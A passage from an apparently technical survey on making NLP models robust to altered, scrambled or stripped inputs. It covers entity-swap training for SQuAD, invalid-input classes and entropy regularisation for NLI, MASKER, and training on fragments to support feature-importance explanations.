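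A side experiment tested how much SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions had helped. With one round of entity swaps and 32 candidates, the search succeeded on 70% of questions for a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 and on 34% for one trained on SQuAD 2.0. Welbl and colleagues attribute the drop to the unanswerable questions, but warn that the SQuAD 1.1 result is hard to interpret. That model must always pick a span, and the old answer may be the best one available. Some of the difference could therefore come from the SQuAD 2.0 model having the option not to answer.

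Both of their defences add altered questions, labelled "no answer", to the training data. Data augmentation picks entity swaps at random. Adversarial training uses swaps that a small search has found to fool the current model. The researchers drew new swaps throughout training. They tested the defences on SQuAD 2.0 and, using a smaller version of BERT, on NewsQA, a similar dataset of questions about news articles.

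| Dataset and training | Error rate, 32 candidates | Error rate, 256 candidates | F1, answerable questions | Accuracy, unanswerable questions | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, standard | 44.0 | 54.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, random swaps | 4.5 | 18.9 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, searched swaps | 11.0 | 28.3 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| NewsQA, standard | 34.2 | 37.3 | 53.1 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
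| NewsQA, random swaps | 7.1 | 20.8 | 53.6 | 62.1 | 55.3 |
| NewsQA, searched swaps | 20.1 | 29.1 | 50.4 | 67.1 | 53.9 |

Training on random swaps worked better than training on swaps found by search, although random deletions had not helped in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Welbl and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the examples the search produced. Another likely reason is that a random entity swap usually makes a question unanswerable, so the model learns from a correct label whether or not it currently gets the question wrong.

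With random swaps, the model kept the same overall score on SQuAD 2.0 but gained 4.7 points on unanswerable questions and lost 4.9 on answerable ones, so part of the lower error rate may come from declining to answer more often. That can't be the whole explanation, because on NewsQA random swaps cut the error rate from 37.3% to 20.8% while scores on both types of question rose slightly.

Labelling altered inputs "no answer" only works if the task has such a label. Dialogue systems don't, and Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, used a max-margin loss instead. They worked with chat logs in which people give technical support for Ubuntu, an operating system. They negated verbs or replaced words with antonyms, so that "You need to install Ubuntu" became "You need to uninstall Ubuntu". Neither change had a significant effect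 on how closely two dialogue models' responses matched the original ones. For an original context $s$, its altered version $a$ and the original response $t$, they added the loss

$$\max\bigl(0,\; M + \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid s)\bigr)$$

with a margin $M$ of 0.1. If the log-probability of the response is −40.00 in the original context and −40.05 in the altered one, the loss is 0.05. It vanishes once the gap reaches 0.1. After training with negations, the better-known of the two models, VHRED, matched the original responses less closely when the context was negated. Its F1 score for technical verbs, which is low for every model on this task, fell from 6.06 to 5.01. On unaltered contexts the score stayed about the same (5.94 before training, 6.07 after).

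The loss only requires the old response to become less likely, so a worse response to a negated context can satisfy it as well as a better one. When people compared responses to ordinary contexts, they preferred the original model's response in 41% of cases and that of the model trained on negations in 34%. They preferred the model trained on antonyms to the original by 40% to 31%.

### Changes that the training did not include

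Training with entity swaps might have worked partly because the model memorised the substituted names, as Jia and Liang's retrained model had. Welbl and colleagues therefore repeated the search using names that were not on the training list. The error rate on SQuAD 2.0 was 20.7% after training with random swaps, compared with 51.7% for the standard model. This was close to the result with the old names. The model had not simply memorised the list, although the new test used the same kind of edit.

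AddSent differs more from the training data, because it adds a misleading sentence to the paragraph and leaves the question intact. Training with random entity swaps raised BERT's F1 score on it from 66.0% to 70.3%. On the easier version, where the misleading sentence is picked at random, the score rose from 74.9% to 76.5%. All of these questions have answers, so the model can't have gained by declining to answer more often. However, the two kinds of change are related, because both require a model to detect that the question and a sentence in the paragraph name different people or places.

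Training against undersensitivity can also make models worse at handling harmless rewordings. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, built a test from SQuAD examples, changing the meaning of some and rewording others with synonyms. BERT's F1 score on the reworded examples was 73.1% after training on ordinary data, but 26.4% after training only on examples of altered meaning. The score of an older model, Mnemonic Reader, fell from 67.0% to 52.0%. Zhou and colleagues observed that most models learned to choose the "unanswerable" option for examples of altered meaning. BERT may have done the same with anything that looked altered, including the reworded examples.

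Their remedy, posterior regularisation, corrects the model's output with outside knowledge about words. For each candidate answer $y$, it compares the question with the sentence that contains the answer. It then rescales the model's probability:

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\exp\Bigl(C \sum_l \lambda_l f_l(x, y)\Bigr)$$

The three constraint scores $f_l$ cover entities, synonyms and antonyms, and verbs. Each is positive when the question and sentence agree and negative when they conflict, and $C$ and $\lambda_l$ are weights. Suppose a question asks about a city in Canada, and the model gives 0.7 to "New York", from a sentence about America, and 0.3 to "unanswerable". If the entity score for "New York" is −1, the other scores are zero and the weights are 1, then 0.7 shrinks to about 0.26. After rescaling, "New York" has 0.46 and "unanswerable" has 0.54.

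With this correction, the BERT model trained only on altered meanings scored 66.1% on rewordings. When training included both kinds of example, Mnemonic Reader scored 72.4% on altered meanings and 69.7% on rewordings, compared with 69.0% and 63.6% without the correction. But on ordinary questions it scored 72.8%, below the 76.5% it reached when trained on ordinary data alone. The transfer to rewordings is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the word lists, which give the method the relations between words directly. The test also favors the method because the rewordings are synonym substitutions. Zhou and colleagues inspected 100 of the remaining errors and found that 71 occurred because the method failed to extract the right words or find the relation between them.

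An experiment with unaltered test questions gives better evidence about how a model uses the question. Welbl and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD 1.1 questions about people, dates or numbers, using only paragraphs with one possible answer of the right type. A model could answer every "how many" question in training by picking the only number in the paragraph. The test paragraphs contained several candidates, so the rest of the question mattered. As a control, the researchers mixed the training and test data and split them again, which removed the difference between the two sets.

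| Type of answer | F1, biased training data | With random entity swaps added | F1, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

The largest gain was 10.9 points, on numerical questions. Every test question is complete and has an answer, so neither caution about odd text nor a habit of declining to answer could have produced this gain. Training on unanswerable questions must have made the model use more than the type of answer. When the researchers used all of the test data, without setting part of it aside for tuning, the gains fell to 10.0 points for numbers, 2.4 for dates and 0.3 for people. Even in the more favourable setup, entity swaps closed only about a third of the gap to the mixed data for numbers and dates, and less than a quarter for people.

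## Teaching pretrained models to reject scrambled or stripped text, 2021

In 2021, Gupta and colleagues returned to the problem of unreadable text. By then, large pretrained transformers had replaced the small recurrent networks that Feng and colleagues studied. Pretraining had raised scores on ordinary test sets, but the new models still gave confident labels to nonsense. In one MultiNLI pair, RoBERTa correctly predicts that the premise entails the hypothesis "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past", with a probability of 0.99. When the words of the hypothesis are sorted alphabetically ("back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the"), the probability of entailment is still 0.97.

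### Nine ways to destroy a text

Gupta and colleagues designed nine transformations that turn ordinary text into invalid inputs. In tasks with two texts, they changed only one. Four transformations reorder words. Another four rank words by importance, using much the same gradient method as input reduction, and mostly delete or overwrite the least important half.

The last uses phrase-based statistical machine translation (PBSMT), an older translation method. The researchers trained one system per label to "translate" premises into hypotheses, using only pairs with that label. With so little data, the systems produced ungrammatical text full of phrases typical of the label. One premise describes a building unsuitable for people with heart problems. The system for contradictions turned it into "there was no way to the is unsuitable for the park and infirm", which RoBERTa labelled a contradiction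 with 99.71% probability.

The table shows how often crowd workers judged the resulting sentences incomprehensible and how often RoBERTa kept its label on MultiNLI, where chance is 33.3%.

| Transformation | What it does | Judged invalid by people (%) | Agreement on MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | Puts the words in alphabetical order | 94.07 | 79.1 |
| Reverse | Reverses the word order | 95.59 | 76.9 |
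| Shuffle | Reorders words at random until no original word pair survives | 94.20 | 79.4 |
| CopySort | Uses the sorted premise as the hypothesis | 95.42 | 90.5 |
| Drop | Deletes the least important half of the words | 85.79 | 69.4 |
| Repeat | Overwrites that half with one of the most important words | 100.00 | 49.7 |
| Replace | Overwrites that half with random words | 91.21 | 63.0 |
| CopyOne | Uses the premise's most important word as the whole hypothesis | 100.00 | 80.4 |
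| PBSMT | Generates a hypothesis with a translation system | 79.92 | 57.0 |

Gupta and colleagues report an average agreement of 82.4% on reordered text, although their four figures average 81.5%. RoBERTa's confidence averaged 94.6% across all the transformed pairs, compared with 98.3% on the originals. The results were similar for sentiment analysis and for paraphrase detection, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing.

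CopySort and CopyOne discard the old hypothesis, so agreement for them means the share of pairs that the model labels as entailment, its usual answer when a hypothesis repeats the premise's words. The CopyOne figure is weak evidence of a fault, because a reader might reasonably accept "dog" as entailed by a premise that describes a dog. The workers who called all of these one-word texts invalid were judging whether a sentence made sense, not whether the premise entailed it.

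In a second test, crowd workers tried to label transformed NLI pairs, reconstructing the text as best they could. They got 35% right, compared with 77% for the original pairs. On sentiment, where chance is 50%, their accuracy fell from 83% to 49%. So the transformations removed most of the information people use to label the text.

No form of pretraining that Gupta and colleagues tried solved the problem. All eleven models they compared averaged between about 67% and 76% agreement over the nine transformations. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa did slightly worse than the smaller ones. ESIM, the older recurrent model, averaged 73.5% with only pretrained word vectors, and RoBERTa averaged 71.7%. The two had different weaknesses. RoBERTa kept its label more often than ESIM on reordered text (82.4% against 74.2%) but less often when the gradient method chose which words to alter (65.6%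 against 75.3%).

### Better calibration, same labels

If the problem is general overconfidence, standard calibration methods should help. Gupta and colleagues tested label smoothing, temperature scaling and focal loss on MultiNLI. Focal loss multiplies each example's usual loss by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the right label and $\gamma$ was set to 2. Examples the model already gets right with high confidence therefore have little effect on training.

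| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Agreement, reordered (%) | Agreement, gradient-based (%) | Agreement, PBSMT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.31 | 0.11 | 82.35 | 60.65 | 57.02 |
| Label smoothing | 86.89 | 0.06 | 81.85 | 59.51 | 56.30 |
| Focal loss | 86.98 | 0.05 | 80.39 | 60.32 | 56.49 |
| Temperature scaling | 87.31 | 0.09 | 81.49 | 59.18 | 57.04 |

The untreated model's gradient-based figure is lower here than the 65.6% above, apparently because it leaves out CopyOne. All three methods reduced the calibration error but barely changed agreement. Gupta and colleagues conclude that calibration does not improve a model's response to invalid inputs.

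The test shows that calibrated models keep their labels on nonsense, but it doesn't measure how confident they remain. With label smoothing and focal loss, the labels could have changed. With temperature scaling they could not, because the method adjusts only the model's confidence. The researchers used a temperature of 3.21, which would change probabilities of 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025 to about 0.61, 0.20 and 0.20. Other researchers later tested calibration on fact verification.

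### A threshold, an entropy term and an extra class

Gupta and colleagues then compared three ways to make a model recognise invalid text.

The simplest method requires no extra training. It applies temperature scaling to the model's probabilities and treats an input as invalid if its highest probability is below a threshold $\theta$. To choose $\theta$ for a task with $N$ labels, the researchers set aside a tenth of the training data and tried values from $1/N$ to 1 in steps of 0.001. Among the thresholds that kept accuracy on ordinary examples within 3% of its original value, they chose the one that caught the most invalid inputs.

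The second remedy is entropy regularisation, as in the 2018 work on reduced inputs, but with all nine transformations as the source of invalid text. Gupta and colleagues print the loss as

$$L = L_D + \lambda H_{D'}$$

where $L_D$ is the usual loss on ordinary examples and $H_{D'}$ is the entropy of the model's output on invalid ones. The sign must be a misprint. Training minimises the loss, so adding the entropy would make the model more certain about nonsense. The term has to be subtracted:

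$$L = L_D - \lambda H_{D'}$$

They set $\lambda = 0.1$ because larger values tended to lower accuracy on ordinary text. Average agreement on invalid inputs fell to 35%, close to chance for NLI, and confidence fell substantially. This model cannot reject an input on its own, so they also gave it a threshold for the comparison.

The third remedy adds the label "invalid", so an NLI model has four labels instead of three and learns them all with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For both trained remedies, the researchers picked half of the training examples at random and made all nine invalid versions of each. They sometimes had to use fewer gradient-based versions, because with too many the model stopped learning and gave every input the same label.

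| Method | MultiNLI accuracy (%) | MultiNLI invalid inputs caught (%) | SNLI accuracy (%) | SNLI invalid inputs caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.31 | | 90.87 | |
| Threshold only | 83.40 | 57.95 | 88.01 | 54.68 |
| Entropy regularisation and threshold | 86.11 | 89.22 | 89.65 | 93.54 |
| Extra "invalid" class | 85.44 | 97.10 | 90.88 | 98.41 |

The threshold alone is a poor filter. It lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by almost four points and still missed 42% of the invalid inputs, so the original model's confidence on nonsense overlaps heavily with its confidence on ordinary text. This result also partly addresses the gap in the calibration test, since these probabilities had already been temperature-scaled.

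The extra class caught the most invalid inputs on both datasets, probably in part because it gives a stronger training signal. If the model gives a scrambled pair probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the top logit is about 0.17 in size, and the weight of 0.1 reduces this to 0.017. An extra class that starts with almost no probability produces a gradient of nearly 0.95 on the same logit, over fifty times as much. A separate label also lets the model be unsure about a hard but valid pair without appearing to reject it.

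Hendrycks and colleagues had found the opposite in 2018, that a reject class worked less well than training for uniform outputs. The results may differ because Hendrycks and colleagues tested on outliers from sources the model had never seen, whereas Gupta and colleagues tested on the same nine transformations they had trained on.

The paper's abstract says that models can learn to recognise invalid inputs "without a drop in performance". This holds for SNLI, but accuracy fell from 87.31% to 85.44% on MultiNLI and by 0.6 to 1.3 points on the other three datasets. Gupta and colleagues mention a trade-off when they discuss entropy regularisation. A drop of 1.9 points may be acceptable in exchange for catching 97% of the nonsense, but it affects every user who sends ordinary text. The paper doesn't report how much of the loss comes from rejecting valid pairs and how much from mislabelling them.

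### Carry-over to other kinds of nonsense

Nobody knows in advance how an input will be garbled. In the appendix, Gupta and colleagues train the extra class on one transformation at a time and test it on all nine. The table shows the percentage of invalid inputs caught when the class is trained on each of five of the nine transformations.

| Trained on | Shuffle | CopySort | Replace | Drop | CopyOne | PBSMT |
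|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 99.4 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 29.3 | 89.2 | 49.3 |
| CopySort | 67.8 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 29.9 | 0.1 |
| Replace | 49.2 | 3.7 | 99.1 | 19.3 | 36.3 | 65.2 |
| Drop | 94.4 | 97.7 | 82.9 | 94.8 | 97.6 | 42.0 |
| PBSMT | 21.3 | 36.5 | 76.6 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 98.6 |

Gupta and colleagues report strong transfer within each group of transformations, but their results support this only for most of the reorderings and part of the gradient-based group. A model trained on any one of Sort, Reverse and Shuffle detected at least 97% of the texts altered by the other two. In the gradient-based group, a model trained on Replace detected only 19.3% of the texts with dropped words, and one trained on CopyOne detected 15.9%. Training on CopySort barely carried over to text outside the reordering group, perhaps because the model learned to detect that the hypothesis repeats the premise.

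Drop is the transformation closest to input reduction, and models trained on the other eight detected it poorly. The best result, from training on PBSMT, was 58.6% detection. Training a model on scrambled text therefore does little to help it reject truncated text. Models trained on Drop, however, detected more than 90% of every kind of reordering.

The extra class seems to detect how a text was made more than whether it makes sense. People judged only 79.9% of the PBSMT sentences invalid, yet a model trained on such sentences flagged 98.6% of new ones, so it must have rejected some comprehensible sentences. The gap is much larger than the standard error of the human figure, which is about four points for a sample of 100. Nguyen and colleagues' image classifier had made the same kind of mistake with recognisable pictures.

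### Maximum entropy on permuted sentences

In the same month, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) published *UnNatural Language Inference*, which focuses on word order. They made 100 versions of each premise-hypothesis pair, shuffling both texts so that no word kept its position, and recorded how many versions were labelled correctly. The large RoBERTa model labelled at least one shuffled version correctly for 98.7% of MultiNLI pairs, while its accuracy on the original pairs was 90.6%.

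The 98.7% figure overstates the problem. A model that guessed at random among three labels would almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 100 attempts, so it would score almost 100%. The average share of permuted versions that got the right label is more informative. It was 70.7% for pairs the model had originally labelled correctly and 38.3% for pairs it had originally got wrong. For InferSent, the older recurrent model, the share for originally correct pairs was 84.2%, so pretraining had helped somewhat on this measure.

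Two NLI experts labelled 200 permuted pairs and got 58.1% and 37.8% right. RoBERTa got all of them right, but only because the researchers had chosen permutations it labelled correctly. The first expert's score is well above chance, which suggests that a patient reader can work out some scrambled pairs.

As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MultiNLI with one permuted version of each pair. They trained it to raise the likelihood of the right label on the original pair and the entropy of its predictions on the permuted one. This requires minimising Gupta and colleagues' corrected loss with $\lambda = 1$. The formula Sinha and colleagues printed has both signs reversed, so minimising it as written would also make the right labels less likely. The table shows results on MultiNLI, SNLI and Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a harder dataset that people wrote to fool models.

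| Test set | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Pairs with at least one permutation labelled correctly, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 90.5 | 90.8 | 98.4 | 32.8 |
| SNLI test | 88.2 | 88.8 | 98.3 | 32.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 45.6 | 47.0 | 89.0 | 33.3 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 27.1 | 25.8 | 88.0 | 33.3 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 26.8 | 24.3 | 89.2 | 33.4 |

Accuracy rose slightly on three of the five and fell slightly on two. The figures in the last two columns fell sharply, to a third. Choosing labels for permuted pairs at random would not produce this result, because nearly every pair would still have at least one correctly labelled version among its 100. The retrained model must instead give almost all versions of a pair the same label, which is right for a third of the pairs. The simplest explanation is that it gives every scrambled pair one default label.

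Sinha and colleagues note that no model came close to zero and see room for improvement. But a model could reach zero only by avoiding the right label on text where it supposedly can't identify that label. On such text, a three-label model can do little better than give the labels nearly equal probabilities and always pick the same one. The published results don't include the probabilities after training, so they don't show whether these are nearly equal.

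### Low confidence without context

Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) developed *MASKER* for classifiers that rely on a few keywords. A model trained to recognise text about the company Apple, for example, may mislabel "I ate an apple this morning" as being about the company and miss an article that mentions only Tim Cook. MASKER trains the model to have low confidence on stripped text and adds a second task that rewards attention to the words other than the keywords.

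To choose keywords, Moon and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier, add up each word's attention scores over the whole dataset and take the top $10 \times K$ words for a task with $K$ classes. Their method then uses two altered copies of each text for training.

1. In one copy, they hide each keyword with a probability of 0.5, and the model has to predict the hidden words from the rest. For "the watch strap broke after a week", it would have to recover "watch" from words such as "strap".
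2. In the other copy, they hide each word that is not a keyword with a probability of 0.9. The model should then give every class the same probability, even if "watch" is still visible.

The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reconstruct}} + \lambda_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, f(\hat{\mathbf{x}})\bigr)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $L_{\text{reconstruct}}$ is the loss for predicting hidden keywords, and the last term measures how far the output on the stripped text $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$. Apart from a constant, the last term is the same as the loss in outlier exposure, so its gradient stays large when the model is very confident.

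Moon and colleagues tested how well a model's confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar text. They trained on Amazon reviews of a quarter of the product types and used reviews of the rest as outliers. They also trained on food reviews and tested on film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB. All the models in the table are versions of BERT with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so they can give every class a low score.

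| Training | Outlier detection, Amazon (AUROC, %) | Food to SST-2, accuracy (%) | Food to IMDB, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.56 | 64.57 | 81.34 |
| Reconstruction, random keywords | 80.52 | 78.79 | 84.56 |
| Low confidence, random keywords | 81.51 | 79.50 | 84.61 |
| Reconstruction, attention keywords | 83.33 | 75.57 | 79.32 |
| Low confidence, attention keywords | 82.60 | 75.80 | 82.13 |
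| Both, attention keywords | 85.48 | 80.02 | 85.57 |

AUROC is the chance that a familiar text gets higher confidence than an outlier. The two terms together did best in every column, and accuracy on familiar text did not fall. On the Amazon classes, it rose from 84.66% to 85.15%.

The gains on film reviews support Moon and colleagues' claim that the model uses more of the text. They are more relevant to that claim than any score on scrambled text, because the reviews are complete texts with a right answer. Support for the keyword explanation is less clear. When only one of the two terms was used, random keywords worked better than attention keywords on both film collections, and on SST-2 they came within about half a point of the full method. Much of the improvement may come from hiding and recovering words of any kind.

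The NLI models were trained on the telephone conversations in MultiNLI and tested on its letters and face-to-face conversations. BERT's accuracy rose from 77.4% to 80.4% on letters and from 77.5% to 78.5% on face-to-face conversations. RoBERTa and ALBERT, another pretrained transformer, gained between 0.3 and 5.9 points. Every figure comes from a single run. All of these texts come from the same dataset, in which more than half of the labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone, so a model could improve on this test without making better use of the premise.

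### Rejecting nonsense and reading ordinary text

A model with an "invalid" class must use word order to reject a shuffled sentence, but it can still choose between entailment and contradiction without it. Its loss on ordinary examples is the same as before, so a word such as "sleeping" or "nobody" is still just as useful for predicting the label.

Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on shuffled MultiNLI examples and tested it on ordinary ones. It scored 84.56%, compared with 87.31% after normal training. On sentiment classification, the scores were 91.97% and 94.04%. They conclude that the models don't use the kind of evidence a person would use. The result also shows that a model can learn to label most MultiNLI pairs without using word order. Adding scrambled examples with their own label doesn't stop a model from doing this on the ordinary examples.

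In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) looked for effects on well-formed text. Their method also adds an "invalid" label, but all of the invalid examples are permutations. They cut a text into pieces of one, two or three words and shuffle them, so some examples keep short stretches of correct order. The training data has one invalid example for every valid one. BERT trained this way on MultiNLI flagged at least 94% of permuted MultiNLI pairs and wrongly flagged 1.36% of ordinary ones. It did about as well on permuted pairs from ANLI, which it had not trained on.

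They then tested the model on HANS, whose pairs are all grammatical. In one type of pair, the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise. For example, "The singer laughed" appears in "The nurse behind the singer laughed" but does not follow from it. BERT's accuracy on non-entailments of this type rose from 0.58% to 38.14%. In another type, the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, such as "The nurse slept" in "If the nurse slept, the singer laughed". Accuracy on these non-entailments rose from 2.66% to 11.48%. For both types, accuracy on entailments stayed above 99%.

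This is the best evidence that learning to reject scrambled text changes how a model reads intact text. The "invalid" label does not help on HANS, because the HANS sentences are well formed and rejecting them would count as an error or leave the score to chance. The change is only partial, however. The model still wrongly predicted entailment for most of the non-entailments, and on both types it did worse than random guessing between the two answers.

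Two other experiments in the paper had negative results. In one, Al-Negheimish and colleagues first taught BERT to tell intact Wikipedia sentences from permuted ones, then used it in a system for DROP, a reading comprehension dataset that requires arithmetic and counting. The system still gave the same answers when the question's words were permuted. BERT had learned to detect scrambling, but this didn't affect the system's answers on DROP until the system had an explicit way to reject an input.

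The other experiment used SWAG, where a model is given a sentence and picks the most likely of four continuations. Training included a fifth option for invalid input, which the test left out. Scrambling the words in the continuations lowered accuracy almost to chance, as it should, but scrambling the opening sentence made little difference, even though the model had been trained on scrambled openings. Al-Negheimish and colleagues traced this to the data, because a model given only the continuations can still answer 60% of the questions correctly.

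Whether a model should reject scrambled text is also debatable, because later language models often answer correctly from it. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it* (2024) found that shuffling the words of the supporting facts barely affected large language models' answers, and raises the possibility that the models restore the order internally. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models received written-out reasoning for competition mathematics problems with all its words shuffled, and still got between 62% and 90% of the answers right, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced the original ones. The shuffled text still contained most of the useful information, so answering from it isn't necessarily a fault.

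Restoring word order and noticing that it is wrong are separate abilities, though. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) tested whether language models could recognise ungrammatical sentences. The models averaged 71.6% on errors made by shuffling words and 87.9% on other errors, a gap that people don't show.

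## Whether a reduced input shows what a model relies on, 2021 to 2024

An SNLI model may still answer "contradiction" after the hypothesis has been cut to "dancing". This may be weak evidence that the model relied on "dancing" in the full sentence, because one-word hypotheses are rare in SNLI. Reduced inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike anything in the training data. The same objection applies to many other methods that explain a prediction by removing words and measuring the change in the model's confidence. From 2021, several groups tried to address this problem by routinely including text with missing words in training.

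### Answers that the data did not shape

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) gave the strongest form of the objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They began by arguing that when words are removed from a single trained model's input and its output changes, the removal clearly caused the change. They were rejecting a more common version of the objection, that removing words both takes away information and makes the text unfamiliar to the model, so nobody can tell which of the two changed its answer. They argued that asking what the model would have answered if such text had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

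Hase and colleagues base their own argument on what people take an explanation to mean. Someone who hears that "dancing" was important to a prediction expects to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence during training. On unfamiliar text, though, the output also depends on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and design choices made before training. The training data contain no text of that kind, so they can't correct these influences. Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey something other than what people expect.

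They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with the mask token, BERT's placeholder for a hidden word, and seeing how much the output changes. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the mask token 0.50. The importance of "superb" is then 0.45. If a second training run with different starting weights produces a model that also gives "superb" 0.95 but gives the mask token 0.90, the importance is only 0.05. The two models treat "superb" identically, and the sentiment data never contained the mask token, so the difference between the two explanations comes from chance.

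The argument doesn't show how large these influences are in practice, and Hase and colleagues did not measure them separately. A second model with a different architecture usually gave Feng and colleagues' reduced hypotheses the same label as the first, which suggests that these influences don't dominate on SNLI.

Hase and colleagues did show that the way a researcher removes words matters. They trained BERT and RoBERTa models on SNLI and on the film reviews in SST-2, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared five ways of doing this:

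- deleting the tokens, as input reduction does
- replacing each with the mask token
- setting their embeddings to zero
- blocking the model's attention to them
- averaging the predictions over words that a language model considers plausible in the gaps

The surviving words were chosen the same way each time, so the differences in accuracy come from how the other words were removed. For BERT on SST-2, replacing them with zero embeddings was up to 10.45 points worse than replacing them with mask tokens. For RoBERTa on SST-2, deleting them was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention to them. Averaging over plausible replacement words, which should give the most natural text, was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method.

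### Training on fragments with the true label

If the problem is that fragments are unfamiliar to the model, an obvious remedy is to train the model on them. Hase and colleagues call their version of this Counterfactual Training. It is unrelated to the examples Kaushik and colleagues collected, which were edited so that the label changes. Each training step works as follows.

1. Copy every example in the batch.
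2. In each copy, keep a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and remove the rest.
3. Train on the originals and the copies together, giving each copy the label of its original.

After this training, BERT was up to 22.9 points more accurate on SNLI fragments, and the choice of removal method almost stopped mattering.

The researchers then looked for the fragment of each test input that best preserved the model's confidence. One of their methods tried up to 1,000 random subsets of each size. The last two columns of the table show how much the model's confidence fell from the full input to the best fragment this method found, averaged over the four sizes. A negative number means the model was more confident on the fragment.

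| Dataset | Accuracy, standard (%) | Accuracy, trained on fragments (%) | Confidence lost, standard (points) | Confidence lost, trained on fragments (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 | 85.08 | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 | 92.43 | −0.91 | 2.70 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 74.16 | 73.76 | −0.58 | −2.51 |
| FEVER | 89.66 | 89.72 | −1.51 | −1.24 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 58.81 | 57.35 | −17.05 | −12.69 |
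| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 68.96 | 67.76 | −7.42 | −5.97 |

Accuracy falls by an average of 0.7 points. On SNLI, the standard model was slightly more confident on its best fragments than on full pairs, which repeats the 2018 finding in a pretrained transformer. Training on fragments removed this effect, so it seems that much of the standard model's confidence on SNLI fragments depended on their being unfamiliar.

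On the last four datasets, the trained model was still more confident on the best fragment than on the full text. This may not be a fault, because the researchers shortened only the document and left the question or claim whole. Five per cent of a typical FEVER document is still about 14 words, which can easily include the phrase needed to judge the claim.

### What an ideal reader would answer

Hase and colleagues argue that an optimal model would base its prediction on the evidence left in the input, while accounting for the evidence that is missing. On this view, it can be right to reward a model for answering "contradiction" even when the only word left of the hypothesis is "sleeping". The same fragment can come from many training examples with different labels, and the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions of those labels. Entropy regularisation instead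 trains the model to give every label equal probability, whatever the fragment.

A toy language in Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, makes the difference exact. Each sequence has 17 random digits, all 0 or 1, followed by an equals sign and then whichever digit was more common. Suppose a reader can see just one of the 17 digits, a 1. The majority is 1 if at least eight of the 16 hidden digits are also 1s, so the probability is

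$$\sum_{j=8}^{16} \binom{16}{j}\frac{1}{2^{16}} \approx 0.60$$

The same calculation gives the ideal answer for any other set of visible digits.

| Visible digits | Ideal probability that the majority is 1, and the target of true-label training | Target of entropy regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Three 1s | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Nine 1s | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When no digits are visible, there is no evidence and the two targets agree. When a single 1 is visible, the evidence is weak, and entropy regularisation trains the model to ignore it. When nine 1s are visible, the answer is certain, but the entropy target is still 0.50. Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained only on full sequences was too confident when it saw a few digits, while a model trained on random subsets gave probabilities close to the ideal. The two models predicted full sequences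 equally well.

The targets agree on an empty input only because the labels 0 and 1 are equally common. If 70% of a dataset's examples had the same label, an ideal reader given an empty input would assign that label a probability of 0.70, while a model trained for maximum entropy would assign it 0.50.

Once "Broncos" is removed from the Super Bowl question, for example, a careful reader would divide the probability about evenly between Stanford University and the San Jose State facility, but the 2018 model stayed confident in Stanford University. True-label training would pull the model's probabilities towards an even split between the two places if the training data had enough similar cases. Entropy regularisation would push them towards equal values for every position in the paragraph, including words that could never answer a "where" question.

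True-label training makes the results of removal tests easier to interpret, but it doesn't discourage the shortcuts that a partial-input model exploits. It teaches the model the proportions found in the training data, including those that come from artifacts. In SNLI, for example, "sleeping" is associated with contradiction, so a model that learns to read fragments well will learn that association too.

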